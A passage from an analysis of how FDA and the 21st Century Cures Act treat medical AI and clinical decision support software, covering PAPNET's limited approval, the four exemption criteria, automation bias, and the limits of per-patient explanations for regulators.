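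The agency's advisers unanimously supported approval in August 1995 but stressed that doctors must not use PAPNET to diagnose cancer. FDA approved it that November only to help recheck smears that a laboratory had already reported as negative, according to the agency's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996). PAPNET picked out the 128 most abnormal-looking cells on each slide, and a person examined them. If it overlooked a cancer, the woman would keep the negative result she already had. The approval limited the harm an unexplained error could do, much as the advisory role did in British industry.

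In October 1996 FDA let the company advertise that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many missed abnormalities as a second manual reading of the same number of smears, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. The evidence came from a study of more than 16,000 patients. Yet *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* attributes PAPNET's commercial failure partly to minimal gains in sensitivity for an expensive device. Both can be true if missed cases are rare. Suppose a second manual reading finds one missed case in 1,000 smears and PAPNET finds seven. At the planned price of about $20 a smear, a laboratory would pay $20,000 to find seven cases, six more than by hand.

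### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Congress gave the old idea of human intervention a more demanding form in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Thorogood and colleagues connect the two, and argue that opaque algorithms weaken the exception for software that leaves the decision to a person. Under the Act, software is not a medical device at all if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
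2. It works with medical information about a patient, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29. To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers state what the software is for and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify anything missing or unexpected. FDA expects this however complex the software is, even if the maker considers it proprietary.

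Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional would have no time to review anything. FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's general risk of heart trouble may escape regulation, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours remains a device. Earlier guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, and the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the agency now considers it under the fourth. The law firm Covington thinks this changes little and notes that FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical" (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

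One of FDA's examples of software it does not intend to regulate recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, much as MYCIN did, so MYCIN might have passed. The requirements for a neural network are less clear. FDA's three worked examples for the fourth criterion rely on practice guidelines, a database of clinical studies, and a comparison with similar patients. FDA says that seeing how the logic was applied to their patient helps doctors, but does not say whether a list of attributions would be enough.

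The Act allows black boxes. Software that fails the test is a device, and its maker may have to show FDA that it is safe and effective, as PAPNET's maker did. An explanation cannot exempt every product. PAPNET analysed images and Questar analysed brain signals, so both would fail the first criterion however well their results were explained. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also remains a device.

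### One patient or every input

An assessor and a doctor need different things from an explanation. The assessor has months to study a system but doesn't know which patients it will be used on, so needs to know what it does over the whole range of inputs. The doctor has a few minutes with one patient and needs the reasons that apply to that patient. A proof that a cooling valve always opens above 90°C would satisfy an assessor, but it would not explain to an operator why the valve opened at 70°C. An attribution describes a single case, so it could help the operator but would not show the assessor how the system behaves on other inputs.

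This makes the fourth criterion riskier than it appears. When software meets all four, FDA does not review it as a device, and the doctors who use it have to catch its mistakes while seeing one recommendation at a time. If a network underestimates the danger for one patient in 500, a doctor who uses it on 200 patients a year will see this mistake about once every two and a half years, and may well find the network's reasons convincing. Someone who studied the network across thousands of patients would see the pattern, but the exemption means that FDA does not do this. FDA's advice to publish validation results helps, but it is voluntary.
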